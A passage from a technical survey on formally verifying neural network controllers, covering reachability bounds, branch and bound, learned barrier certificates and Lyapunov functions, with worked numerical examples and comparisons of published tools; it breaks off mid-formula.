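The function $f$ is a linear function of the state plus a weighted sum of the controller's outputs, and that weighted sum is a network with a single output. The linear part has no curvature, so the gradient-Lipschitz constant $L_{\nabla f}$ comes entirely from the controller. A gradient bound accounts for the linear part's slope exactly, whereas the value bound has to allow for that slope in every direction.

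The expression $x-\tanh x$ from the earlier examples is a small closed loop of this kind, with one state and the command $-\tanh x$. Starting from states between 0 and 1, one step gives these enclosures, rounded outwards:

| Method, using a single box | Next state lies between |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0 and 0.239 |
| Controller and physics bounded separately | −0.762 and 1 |
| Value bound | −0.463 and 0.538 |
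| Gradient bound | −0.166 and 0.241 |

The second row shows the earlier interval arithmetic, which ignores the link between state and command. The gradient bound's upper face is nearly exact because the function curves upwards at close to the maximum rate. Its lower face is looser because the bound also allows for equally strong downward curvature, which this function doesn't have between 0 and 1.

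### Keeping the gradient at the centre

Sharifi and Fazlyab built a reachability method on the gradient bound, which normally expands $f$ at the centre of each box. The method uses bound propagation to find limits on each unit's slope and second derivative over the region, then combines them into a bound on the Hessian of $f$.

For networks with one hidden layer, the method uses a local version of Singla and Feizi's matrix bound. For deeper networks, it bounds the Hessian's norm by changing their recursion in two ways. It uses the loop transformation to bound how strongly the input affects each layer, and it multiplies each unit's curvature limit by that unit's influence on the output before taking the maximum over the layer. This second change keeps a sharply curving unit with little influence from inflating the bound, as it can when the maximum curvature and maximum influence are taken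 separately.

The global loop transformation subtracts a linear function whose slope is midway between the smallest and largest possible slopes. Sharifi and Fazlyab found a two-unit example with local ranges where this choice gives a Lipschitz constant of 6.56, worse than the 6.22 from multiplying norms. Setting the slope to half of each unit's largest slope instead gives 6.09, and they proved that this choice is never worse than multiplying norms.

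The resulting bound has the same value and gradient as $f$ at the centre of the box. Linear bound propagation, as in CROWN, bounds each unit's output between two straight lines and combines these lines layer by layer. The final bound generally matches neither the network's value nor its gradient at the centre.

The quadratic remainder makes the method accurate on small boxes but poor on large ones. With six inputs and $L_{\nabla f}=2$, the remainder is 0.0006 on a cube of half-width 0.01, 6 at half-width 1, and 24 at half-width 2. The remainder keeps growing quadratically even though a tanh controller's output levels off for large inputs, so Sharifi and Fazlyab also compute the value bound and keep the smaller of the two.

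### Branch and bound

Large starting sets need splitting. To maximise $f$ over a box, branch and bound keeps a list of smaller boxes that together cover every place where the maximum could be. It also keeps the highest value of $f$ found so far. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute an upper bound on $f$ over every new box, and evaluate $f$ at its centre.
2. Update the highest value found, and discard every box whose upper bound is below it.
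3. Stop if the largest remaining upper bound exceeds the highest value found by no more than a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, split the boxes with the largest upper bounds and start again.

The lower face in the one-state example requires the maximum of $\tanh x-x$ between 0 and 1, which is 0. With the gradient bound and a tolerance of 0.01, splitting one box at a time goes as follows:

| Boxes covering the maximum | Their upper bounds | Highest value found | Gap |
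|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1652 | −0.0379 | 0.2031 |
| 0 to 0.5; 0.5 to 1 | 0.0340; 0.0101 | −0.0051 | 0.0391 |
| 0 to 0.25; 0.25 to 0.5; 0.5 to 1 | 0.0074; 0.0055; 0.0101 | −0.0007 | 0.0108 |
| 0 to 0.25; 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.0074; 0.0055 | −0.0007 | 0.0080 |

The third split halves the box [0.5, 1]. Both halves have upper bounds below −0.0007, so the procedure discards them and stops. It has now proved that the next state is at least −0.0074, whereas the single box gave a lower bound of −0.166.

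The procedure finishes for any positive tolerance. With the value bound, for example, a box's upper bound exceeds the value at its centre by $L_f$ times the distance from centre to corner, and repeated splitting makes this distance as small as necessary. The constants don't need recomputing, because a constant that holds on a box also holds on every part of it.

The gradient can also speed up the search by raising the highest value found, so that more boxes can be discarded. Sharifi and Fazlyab prove that a suitable step along the gradient from a box's centre reaches a point where $f$ is higher by at least a known amount.

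The usual rule is to split a box across its longest side, which shrinks the distance to the corners the most. Sharifi and Fazlyab also tried splitting along every axis in turn and keeping the split with the best bound. On a double integrator (a position and a velocity, with the command acting as acceleration) with a tolerance of 0.001, the two rules needed almost the same number of boxes, but trying every axis took 5.0 seconds instead of 1.0.

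More state variables make splitting much less effective. Halving one side of a six-dimensional cube reduces the gradient bound's remainder by only an eighth. Reducing it to a quarter of its original size requires halving all six sides, which produces 64 boxes.

A proof that the system stays on one side of a plane can often stop early, as soon as every upper bound lies on the safe side, however large the remaining gap. Finding a point on the wrong side also ends the search, but the point is certain to be a real counterexample only on the first step. On later steps, it may start from a state that is in the enclosure but not in the true reachable set. The tolerance likewise measures only the excess added in one step, not the total since the start.

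### Results on a simulated quadrotor

Sharifi and Fazlyab's main test used a linear model of a quadrotor whose state has three position and three velocity coordinates. A model predictive controller, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan its next moves, steered the quadrotor to the origin past two spherical obstacles. They trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 units to imitate this controller. The gradient method proved that the network kept the quadrotor clear of both spheres over ten steps of 0.1 seconds, while ReachLipBnB, which uses only the value bound, ran out of its allotted memory.

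They also counted boxes and measured times at a tolerance of 0.01, using several ways of computing the Lipschitz constants:

| Bound | Source of the Lipschitz constants | Boxes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | LipSDP | 4,890,000 | 679 |
| Gradient | Product of norms | 1,670,000 | 711 |
| Gradient | Local loop transformation | 930,000 | 375 |
| Gradient | LipSDP | 460,000 | 181 |

When both bounds used LipSDP constants, the gradient bound needed about a tenth as many boxes as the value bound and about a quarter of the time. But the gradient bound with crude constants was slightly slower than the value bound with LipSDP constants, so better constants helped about as much as the extra derivative. Computing the LipSDP constants took only about 7 seconds on this small network.

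In 2026, Entesari and Fazlyab tested whether a Hessian helps further, using the same kind of quadrotor and the same network architecture. They compared their method, which takes the smallest of all three bounds, with Sharifi and Fazlyab's gradient method. Both methods used the same technique for the underlying Lipschitz constants. The table gives averages over ten runs, with standard deviations for the times. The last column is the average time divided by the average number of boxes.

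| Tolerance | Method | Boxes | Time (s) | Time per box (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient | 908,000 | 320 ± 13 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | With Hessian | 120,000 | 109 ± 12 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | Gradient | 1,613,000 | 555 ± 45 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | With Hessian | 435,000 | 531 ± 37 | 1.22 |

At the looser tolerance, the Hessian method was about three times as fast. At the tighter tolerance, it still used 73% fewer boxes but saved only 24 seconds, which is less than the standard deviation of either method's running time.

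The saving was so small because each box took longer, since the Hessian method computes a six-by-six matrix of second derivatives and finds its largest eigenvalue. At tolerance 0.01, each box took 2.6 times as long, but there were 7.6 times fewer boxes. At 0.001, each took 3.6 times as long and there were 3.7 times fewer, so the two effects almost cancelled.

The Hessian reduced the number of boxes less at the tighter tolerance, which is surprising because its remainder shrinks fastest on small boxes. This is possibly because Entesari and Fazlyab use the closed-form Hessian bound, whose overshoot generally shrinks at the same rate as the gradient bound's. They ran everything on a CPU, and a GPU could change how the methods compare by processing many boxes at once.

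ReachLipBnB had already shown the same trade-off. Entesari and colleagues tightened each box's bound by temporarily dividing the box into four and bounding the pieces. On a double integrator at tolerance 0.01, this reduced the number of boxes from 4,300 to 2,300 but increased the time from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds. Retraining the network to have a smaller Lipschitz constant reduced both, to 1,500 boxes and 1.1 seconds.

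### Optimising over the starting state

The wrapping effect arises because each step starts from the previous enclosure. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presents DeepNNC, a tool that avoids this by treating the state at a chosen time as a function of the starting state. DeepNNC evaluates that function by simulating the whole closed loop and searches for its maximum and minimum over the starting set, so no enclosure passes from one step to the next. The method uses only a value bound, so it also works for ReLU controllers and nonlinear physics.

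The difficulty is the Lipschitz constant of the whole simulation. Zhang and colleagues prove that one control step of length $\delta$ has a constant of at most

$$(1 + L_u L_\pi\,\delta)\,e^{L_x\delta},$$

where $L_\pi$ is the controller's constant, and $L_x$ and $L_u$ limit how strongly the state and the command affect the rate of change. For $L_x=L_u=1$, $L_\pi=10$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is 2.2 for one step but about 2,800 for ten, even if the controller is in fact calming the system down.

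DeepNNC therefore estimates the constant from its own simulations, multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a safety factor greater than 1. The paper's soundness proof assumes that this constant is large enough. Sampling can't guarantee that, so the enclosures are only estimates.

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepNNC with three tools based on Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial together with a guaranteed error range. These tools carry polynomials through both the network and the physics, which preserves some of the dependence between command and state that interval arithmetic loses. The tests covered six benchmark systems, each with four controllers that used different activations:

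| Tool | Time per controller (s) | Runs with a reported time, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNNC | 0.4 to 3.7 | 24 |
| ReachNN* | 5 to 13,350 | 21 |
| Verisig 2.0 | 7 to 190 | 11 |

Zhang and colleagues report that DeepNNC was on average 768 times faster than ReachNN* and 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0. A single run of 13,350 seconds accounts for about 70% of ReachNN*'s total time, so the 768-fold average is a poor guide to the speedup in a typical case. The third tool, Sherlock, was also slower than DeepNNC on average and handles only ReLU networks.

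DeepNNC's enclosures were also 4% to 77% smaller in area than Verisig 2.0's. They were 1.8 to 26 times as large as the region covered by 1,000 simulated trajectories, which can miss some reachable states. These comparisons favour DeepNNC on speed and tightness, but its enclosures are not guaranteed, unlike those from Taylor-model tools.

DeepNNC's running time also grows quickly with the number of uncertain starting variables, because it adds a nested search for each one. Zhang and colleagues varied six of the 12 state variables in an aircraft model over a small range and concluded that the controller was unsafe.

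### Splitting units instead of inputs

Splitting the input box works well for a handful of state variables but is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin et al., 2024) introduces GenBaB, an extension of linear bound propagation that instead splits the input ranges of individual units inside the network. If a tanh unit receives inputs between −2 and 2, two straight lines enclose its curve only loosely. Splitting this range at 0 gives two curves that each bend in a single direction, and a separate pair of lines encloses each one much more tightly.

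For ReLU, the only sensible place to split is the corner at zero. For other functions, GenBaB finds good splitting points in advance by minimising the total area between the upper and lower lines, and stores them in a table. During verification, it estimates how much each split would improve the final bound and picks a promising unit. On a four-layer network with sine activations and 100 units per layer, this raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%. GenBaB also handles multiplication inside the network, which lets it verify vision transformers. It is part of the tool that won the annual verification contest in 2023 and 2024.

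Neither Sharifi and Fazlyab nor Entesari and Fazlyab timed their methods against GenBaB or DeepNNC. The closest evidence is a test in which Sharifi and Fazlyab put different bounds into their own branch-and-bound procedure and ran one step of the double integrator at tolerance 0.01. The table gives the average number of boxes for each of the four faces:

| Bound | Boxes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
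| Interval bound propagation | 8.5 | 15.6 |
| CROWN | 1 | 3.3 |
| Value | 4 | 0.12 |
| Gradient | 3.5 | 0.04 |

The gradient bound was by far the fastest, but CROWN needed no splitting, so its bounds were tighter on this problem. CROWN took several seconds for very few boxes, and the controller has only 20 hidden units, so most of that time was probably software overhead. On a larger problem, where overhead matters less, the speed ranking could change.

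Sharifi and Fazlyab also compared their gradient method with ReachMM on the full closed loop. ReachMM splits the starting set according to how strongly the system pulls nearby trajectories together. When each tool ran for about one second, the gradient method gave tighter bounds on the states the double integrator could reach, especially at later steps.

To describe each activation better, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) derive quadratic inequalities for tanh that are specific to the range of inputs a unit receives. They use these inequalities in semidefinite programs in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*. Polynomial zonotopes, which are sets defined by polynomials, can follow curved and non-convex reachable sets that a box would overestimate. Sharifi and Fazlyab point out that these sets are harder to check for collisions than boxes, since checking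 a box against a sphere takes only a distance calculation.

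## Proving safety with learned barrier functions

A reachable-set proof usually covers only a limited period. A barrier function can prove safety for all future time, using conditions that a verifier checks at each state separately, so the wrapping effect does not arise. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) preferred barriers to reachable sets for these reasons in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*.

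The hard part is finding a suitable barrier function. The older approach searches among polynomials and generally requires the system's dynamics to be polynomial too. A neural network can represent a much wider range of functions, but a trained network is only a candidate until a verifier proves that it meets the barrier conditions at every state.

### Why the conditions contain a gradient

Let $h$ be the learned function, and call the states with $h(x)\ge 0$ the certified set. If the closed loop moves at the rate $\dot x = F(x)$, the conditions are:

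1. $h(x)\ge 0$ at every starting state.
2. $h(x)<0$ at every unsafe state.
3. $\nabla h(x)\cdot F(x)\ge -\alpha(h(x))$ throughout a region around the certified set.

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, such as $\alpha(h)=h$. By the chain rule, $\nabla h(x)\cdot F(x)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes along a trajectory. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the third condition guarantees that $h$ is at least $h(x_0)e^{-t}$ at time $t$, where $x_0$ is the starting state. So $h$ can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative, and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

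If the designer has not fixed a controller, $F$ also depends on the command $u$, and the third condition only has to hold for at least one permitted command at each state. The function is then called a control barrier function. It can act as a safety filter, which replaces any proposed command with the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

The first two conditions involve only the values of $h$, so a verifier can extend them from samples to whole regions with $L_h$. The third involves the gradient, and $L_h$ does not limit how fast the gradient changes. For example, suppose that the state moves to the right at speed 1 and that

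$$h(x)=0.5x+0.001\sin(1000x).$$

The ripple changes $h$ by at most 0.001, and $L_h$ is only 1.5. But the slope of $h$ is 1.5 at every multiple of 0.00628 and −0.5 halfway between. Samples taken at those multiples would all pass, even though the third condition fails between them near the edge of the certified set. The gradient-Lipschitz constant of this function is 1,000, so a verifier that used it would reject the samples as too far apart.

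To extend the third condition, let $q(x)=\nabla h(x)\cdot F(x)$. Adding and subtracting a mixed term gives

$$q(x)-q(y)=\big[\nabla h(x)-\nabla h(y)\big]\cdot F(x)+\nabla h(y)\cdot\big[F(x)-F(y)\big],$$

and therefore

$$L_q\le L_{\nabla h}\,\sup\|F\|+L_h\,L_F .$$

The first term accounts for the change in the gradient between $x$ and $y$, and the second accounts for the change in the dynamics. If $q$ also includes $\alpha(h(x))$, the constant grows by $L_\alpha L_h$.

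Suppose that $q$ is at least $\gamma$ at every sample and that the samples form a covering set with distance $\varepsilon\le\gamma/L_q$. Then every state $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of some sample $x_i$, so $q(x)\ge q(x_i)-L_q\varepsilon\ge 0$. This argument applies the value bound to $q$, and it already requires $L_{\nabla h}$ because $q$ contains the gradient of $h$. Applying the gradient bound to $q$ would involve one more derivative, so it would require a bound on how fast the Hessian of $h$ changes. Wei and colleagues derived such a bound for 1-Lipschitz layers.

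Zhao and colleagues trained a controller and a barrier together. The controller used ReLU, while the barrier used a version of ReLU with a rounded corner, $0.5z+\sqrt{0.25z^2+0.0001}$, because its gradient had to exist everywhere. The rounding is slight, so the second derivative reaches 25 at zero, compared with a maximum of 0.77 for tanh. A sampling proof for such a barrier would need a very fine covering set. They instead used an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for a state that breaks the conditions and can prove that none exists. In their running example, a car following a straight path, the system had two state variables and the barrier had ten hidden units.

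### Discrete steps and random noise

A system that advances in discrete steps does not need the gradient. The third condition becomes

$$h(\mathrm{next}(x))\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is now a number between 0 and 1. Only values of $h$ appear. The difference between the two sides has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_hL_{\mathrm{next}}+(1-\alpha)L_h$, which is the constant that Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use for verification. The barrier can therefore be a ReLU network. However, the proof covers only the states at each step and leaves open what a continuously moving system does between them.

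Even when a discrete-time system has random noise, the conditions on its certificate don't involve the gradient. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) certifies that a system reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least $\rho$. The certificate $V$ is at most 1 at every starting state, at least $1/(1-\rho)$ at every unsafe state, and falls on average at each step until the system reaches the goal. Because $V$ falls on average, the chance that it climbs from 1 to $1/(1-\rho)$ is at most $1-\rho$.

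For any fixed noise value, moving the current state by a small distance moves the next state by at most $L_{\mathrm{next}}(1+L_\pi)$ times that distance, where $L_{\mathrm{next}}$ now refers to the state and command together. The average of $V$ after one step therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_VL_{\mathrm{next}}(1+L_\pi)$. But $L_V$ must be very large when $\rho$ is close to 1. For $\rho=0.999999$, $V$ has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues instead train a network to represent the logarithm of $V$, which only needs to rise from 0 to 13.8. They report verifying probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

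Noise that acts continuously is harder to handle. Suppose that in a short time $dt$ the state moves by $F\,dt+G\sqrt{dt}\,\xi$, where $G$ is a constant matrix and $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables. In a Taylor expansion of $h$, the noise averages to zero in the gradient term. In the Hessian term it appears squared, which turns $\sqrt{dt}$ into $dt$, so its effect is of the same order as ordinary motion. The average rate of change of $h$ is therefore

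$$\nabla h(x)\cdot F(x)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(G^\top\nabla^2h(x)\,G\big),$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Extending a condition on this rate from samples to a region adds up to $\tfrac12L_{\nabla^2h}\|G\|_F^2$ to $L_q$, where $\|G\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $G$. A smooth gradient is then no longer enough, because the Hessian must be Lipschitz too.

| Type of system | Derivatives of $h$ in the condition | Constants of $h$ needed |
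|---|---|---|
| Discrete steps, with or without noise | None | $L_h$ |
| Continuous time, no noise | Gradient | $L_h$, $L_{\nabla h}$ |
| Continuous time, continuous noise | Gradient and Hessian | $L_h$, $L_{\nabla h}$, $L_{\nabla^2h}$ |

### Learning a barrier from expert demonstrations

The covering-set argument for continuous time comes from *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020). They assume that the physics is known and that an expert, such as a human driver, supplied examples of safe behaviour. Each example is a pair $(x_i,u_i)$ of a state and the expert's command in that state.

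The set $D$ is the union of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ centered on the demonstrated states, so these states form a covering set for $D$. $D$ must lie inside the region that the task's geometry defines as safe. The method then places further samples in a thin layer around $D$. These samples need no commands, so a computer can generate them.

Training aims for three margins:

- $h(x_i)\le-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ at the outer samples. If these lie close enough together for $L_h$, then $h$ is negative throughout the layer, and the certified set cannot extend beyond $D$.
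- $h(x_i)\ge\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ at demonstrated states well inside $D$. States near the edge are exempt, because $h$ needs some distance to fall from positive to negative without becoming too steep.
- $q(x_i,u_i)\ge\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ at every demonstrated state, where $q$ includes $\alpha(h)$. If $\varepsilon\le\gamma_{\text{dyn}}/L_q$, the third barrier condition holds throughout $D$.

The last step uses the expert's command $u_i$ at every state in the ball around $x_i$. A control barrier function needs only one suitable command per state, so the verifier doesn't have to search for a better one. Because the proof relies on the expert's commands, the quality of the demonstrations matters. Robey and colleagues recommend demonstrations in which the system moves directly away from danger, which makes $q$ large without requiring a steeper $h$.

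In principle, training minimises the size of $h$ subject to these margins and to limits on $L_h$ and $L_q$. The Lipschitz limits are difficult to enforce during training, so Robey and colleagues train without them, compute the constants afterwards, and adjust the margins and retrain if the conditions fail. If $h$ is a weighted sum of fixed functions and $\alpha$ is linear, the problem without the Lipschitz limits is convex. For a neural network with weights $\theta$, they minimise

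$$\|\theta\|^2+\lambda_s\sum[\gamma_{\text{safe}}-h(x_i)]_++\lambda_u\sum[h(x_i)+\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}]_++\lambda_d\sum[\gamma_{\text{dyn}}-q(x_i,u_i)]_+ .$$

Here $[z]_+$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Each sum runs over the relevant samples, and the $\lambda$s set the relative weights of the penalties.

Robey and colleagues checked the conditions on a system with two state variables. Their barrier was a weighted sum of 200 cosines, for which bounds on both $L_h$ and $L_{\nabla h}$ have simple formulas. The demonstrations circled the origin, with $\varepsilon=0.0167$ and $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}=0.01$, so $L_q$ could be at most 0.6. The certified set was a ring with inner radius about 0.23 and outer radius about 0.4. However, the check used the gradient norms of $h$ and $q$ at the samples as the local Lipschitz constants. A strict proof would need an upper bound on those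 norms over each whole ball.

Their larger test had six state variables, the positions and headings of two aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. They trained one tanh network with two hidden layers of 64 units on runs by an automatic controller, and another on runs by people playing a browser game. For every starting position simulated, both networks steered the aircraft apart. Robey and colleagues did not verify either network. The only general method they knew for bounding a network's $L_{\nabla h}$ was sampling, although Singla and Feizi published their layer-by-layer bounds in the same year.

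### How many samples a proof needs

Suppose $L_{\nabla h}=2$, $\|F\|\le3$, $L_h=1$, $L_F=4$ and the margin is 0.1. Without the $\alpha$ term, $L_q=2\times3+1\times4=10$, so every state must be within $\varepsilon=0.1/10=0.01$ of a sample.

On a regular grid in $n$ dimensions, the state farthest from any sample is at the corner of a small cube centred on a sample. Mulagaleti and Del Prete therefore set the grid spacing to $2\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. For a region with sides of length 1, this gives:

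| State variables | Grid spacing | Samples | Time at a billion checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0141 | 5,041 | 5 microseconds |
| 4 | 0.01 | 100 million | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 0.0082 | 3.5 trillion | 58 minutes |
| 12 | 0.0058 | $7.7\times10^{26}$ | 24 billion years |

Including $\alpha(h)=h$ raises $L_q$ from 10 to 11, which increases the six-dimensional grid to about 6 trillion points. Overestimating the curvature bound $L_{\nabla h}$ by a factor of ten enlarges the grid much more, because it raises $L_q$ from 10 to 64 and multiplies the number of points by about 69,000.

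When $\alpha$ is linear, multiplying $h$ by a large number increases the margin and $L_q$ by the same factor, so $\varepsilon$ doesn't change. Only the ratio of the margin to $L_q$ matters, so a good barrier satisfies its conditions by a wide margin without its gradient changing quickly.

Robey and colleagues reduce the number of samples by covering only the states near the demonstrations. This can make the region much smaller, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with its dimension. Shrinking the region also shrinks the certified set.

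### Fewer samples away from the boundary

Deep inside the certified set, $h$ can drop by a large amount and still remain positive. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use this slack to place samples farther apart there. They divide the certified set into layers by the value of $h$ and give each layer its own covering distance.

Suppose that every sample satisfies $h(\mathrm{next}(x))\ge(1-\alpha)h(x)+\delta$. The verifier then tries to prove only the weaker condition $h(\mathrm{next}(x))\ge(1-\bar\alpha)h(x)$ for some $\bar\alpha$ larger than $\alpha$, which still keeps the system inside. In a layer where $h$ is at least $m$, the covering distance can be as large as

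$$\varepsilon=\frac{\delta+(\bar\alpha-\alpha)\,m}{L_h\,(L_{\mathrm{next}}+1-\bar\alpha)} .$$

The slack $(\bar\alpha-\alpha)m$ grows with $m$. At the boundary it is zero, and only the margin $\delta$ remains.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete tested this on a system with two state variables and a barrier with two hidden layers of ten tanh units. With $\bar\alpha=0.4$, treating the set as a single layer required 2,788,210 samples. Dividing the set into 32 layers reduced this to 273,676, and verification took 15 seconds. With $\bar\alpha=0.8$ and 11 layers, 111,581 samples were enough and verification took 5.7 seconds. Much of the time was spent generating points and discarding those outside the layer being checked. The certificate is conditional because they estimated $L_{\mathrm{next}}$ by sampling.

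The same reasoning applies in continuous time, where $\alpha(h)$ provides the slack. Mulagaleti and Del Prete credit Tan and Dimarogonas with an earlier continuous-time method that refines a grid step by step.

Badings and colleagues also refine their grid only where necessary. When a cell fails, their verifier checks whether the cell's centre violates the original condition, without the allowance for the rest of the cell. If it does, no finer grid can help, and the centre goes back into training as a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier splits the cell, making the new cells smaller when the failure is worse.

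### Bounding the gradient over a region

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gradient over one small region at a time instead of using a global Lipschitz constant $L_{\nabla h}$.

Linear bounds on the gradient are harder to compute than linear bounds on the output, because the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of successive layers, and every factor varies with the state. The method first encloses the slope of each activation between two lines. It then encloses each product with a standard device called a McCormick relaxation. If $a$ and $b$ are at least $a_{\min}$ and $b_{\min}$, then $(a-a_{\min})(b-b_{\min})$ cannot be negative, and expanding this product gives

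$$ab\ge a_{\min}\,b+a\,b_{\min}-a_{\min}b_{\min} .$$

The right side is linear in $a$ and $b$. Similar inequalities use the upper limits. Repeating this layer by layer bounds every entry of $\nabla h$ above and below by linear functions of the state.

The verifier approximates the physics with a linear function and a guaranteed error range, then combines this approximation with the gradient through another round of McCormick relaxations. This gives a linear lower bound on the quantity that the third condition requires to be non-negative. The regions are simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). A linear function takes its minimum over a simplex at a corner, so the verifier only has to check the corners. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the simplex across its longest edge and tries again.

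Vertovec and colleagues tested tanh barriers for six systems with two to four state variables. They gave the same networks to dReal, an SMT solver. Each row below is one system, and the method verified all six:

| Units in hidden layers | Regions | Time (s) | dReal time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 | Timed out |
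| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | Not applicable |

On the two problems that dReal finished, the new method was more than 300 times faster than dReal. It ran on a consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per region, compared with about 1 millisecond for the smaller ones. The slowest run took 36 minutes; it used one of the smallest networks but needed three million regions. The regions had to be smallest where $h$ or the third condition was close to zero.

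One formula in the paper's appendix can give an invalid lower bound. For a tanh unit whose input range includes zero, it uses the tangent at the left end of the range as the lower line. This line is a valid bound when the range is symmetric, but not always when it is asymmetric. For inputs between −0.1 and 1, the tangent at −0.1 reaches 0.99 at the right end, where tanh is only 0.76. Using the smaller of the slopes at the two ends would make the line valid. If the software uses the formula as printed, the results in the table need rechecking.

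### Verifying during training

A failed verification shows where the network needs more training, so Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, put branch and bound inside the training loop. Every 20 passes through the training data, a verifier divides the states into boxes and computes a range for $h$, for each entry of its gradient, and for the system's dynamics. It then combines the worst ends of these three ranges as if they were independent, which makes it looser than Vertovec and colleagues' method. If a box still fails at the smallest permitted size, the training loop adds its centre to the training data.

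For an inverted pendulum with two state variables, the barrier was a tanh network with one hidden layer of 36 units. After 200 passes over a fixed set of samples, the network still violated the third condition in places. With the extra samples, the verifier proved the network correct after 240 passes. The whole process, including training, took 1,214 seconds. With an SMT solver in place of the verifier, it took 5,312 seconds and ended without a proof.

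Another method in the comparison trained a barrier in 585 seconds without verification. The barrier violated the condition at about 13 of a million test points, so a smaller test could easily have missed the violations.

Wang and colleagues also trained a barrier with two hidden layers of 256 units for a simulated robot with four state variables. They used it as a safety filter while a second network learned to navigate around an obstacle by trial and error. During training, the robot hit the obstacle several times without the filter and never with it, but the filter also ruled out some safe manoeuvres, so the navigation network earned a lower reward. The paper gives no verification time for this larger barrier. The computation needed for verification still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the filter's guarantee assumes that it can correct the command continuously,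 which a digital controller can't do.

### Barriers made of linear pieces

A ReLU barrier has no finite $L_{\nabla h}$, but the verifier can do without one by handling each linear piece separately. On each piece, $\nabla h$ is a constant vector $a$, so the first term of the product rule is zero and $L_q$ is at most $\|a\|L_F$. At the border between two pieces, the verifier only has to find a single command that satisfies the third condition with the gradients from both sides.

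*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses this piecewise linear structure. The number of pieces can grow quickly with the size of the network, which limits this approach. Vertovec and colleagues write that branch and bound had previously worked only for ReLU barriers, but Wang and colleagues had already applied it to tanh. In Vertovec and colleagues' tests, tanh consistently produced the largest certified sets, which is a reason to use it even though its gradient is more difficult to handle.

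For discrete-time systems, one can choose the barrier's linear pieces in advance. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into simplices with the sampled states at the corners, and makes the barrier linear on each one. The resulting function is equivalent to a ReLU network. The method requires only observed single steps from the sampled states and a known Lipschitz constant for the system, not a model of the physics.

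At each corner of a simplex, the barrier condition must hold with a margin equal to the product of the barrier's maximum slope, the system's Lipschitz constant and the simplex's diameter. The margin only has to cover error in $h$ at the next state, because $h$ is linear within the simplex and interpolating its current value between corners is exact. Strong and colleagues state that the method requires less dense data than a covering-set proof. They demonstrated it on systems with two state variables.

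## Proving stability with learned Lyapunov functions

A barrier function shows that a system stays safe, but not that it reaches its target. For example, a quadrotor that circles forever inside the certified set meets every barrier condition. To prove that a system settles at a target state, engineers use a Lyapunov function. Its value keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction.

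### The conditions

Let the target be the origin, and suppose that the closed loop stays there once it arrives. A function $V$ proves stability if:

1. $V(0)=0$, and $V(x)>0$ at every other state in some region.
2. $\nabla V(x)\cdot F(x)<0$ at every other state in that region, so $V$ falls along every trajectory.
3. For some $c>0$, the level set of states with $V(x)\le c$ lies entirely inside the region.

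A trajectory that starts in the level set stays there, because leaving would require $V$ to rise above $c$. Without such a set, a trajectory could leave the region covered by the proof while $V$ was still falling. Since every trajectory that starts in the level set converges to the target, the set is a proven part of the region of attraction, which contains all states from which the system converges to the target.

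Like the barrier condition, the Lyapunov decrease condition contains a gradient, so extending it from sampled states to a region requires the Lipschitz constant $L_{\nabla V}$ of the gradient as well as the constant $L_V$ of $V$ itself.

### Disturbances and the excluded ball

A persistent disturbance can keep a system from settling exactly at its target. For the system $\dot x=-x+d$ with $|d|\le0.1$ and $V=\tfrac12x^2$, the worst-case rate of change of $V$ is $-x^2+0.1|x|$, which is negative only when $|x|>0.1$. No other choice of $V$ would prove convergence to zero, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 holds the state at $x=0.1$.

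Wei and colleagues therefore require $V$ to fall only outside a ball of radius $\mu$ around the target. If the disturbance has size at most $\epsilon(x)$ and enters through the matrix $G$, the rate of change of $V$ is at most

$$H(x)=\nabla V(x)\cdot F(x)+\|G^\top\nabla V(x)\|\,\epsilon(x),$$

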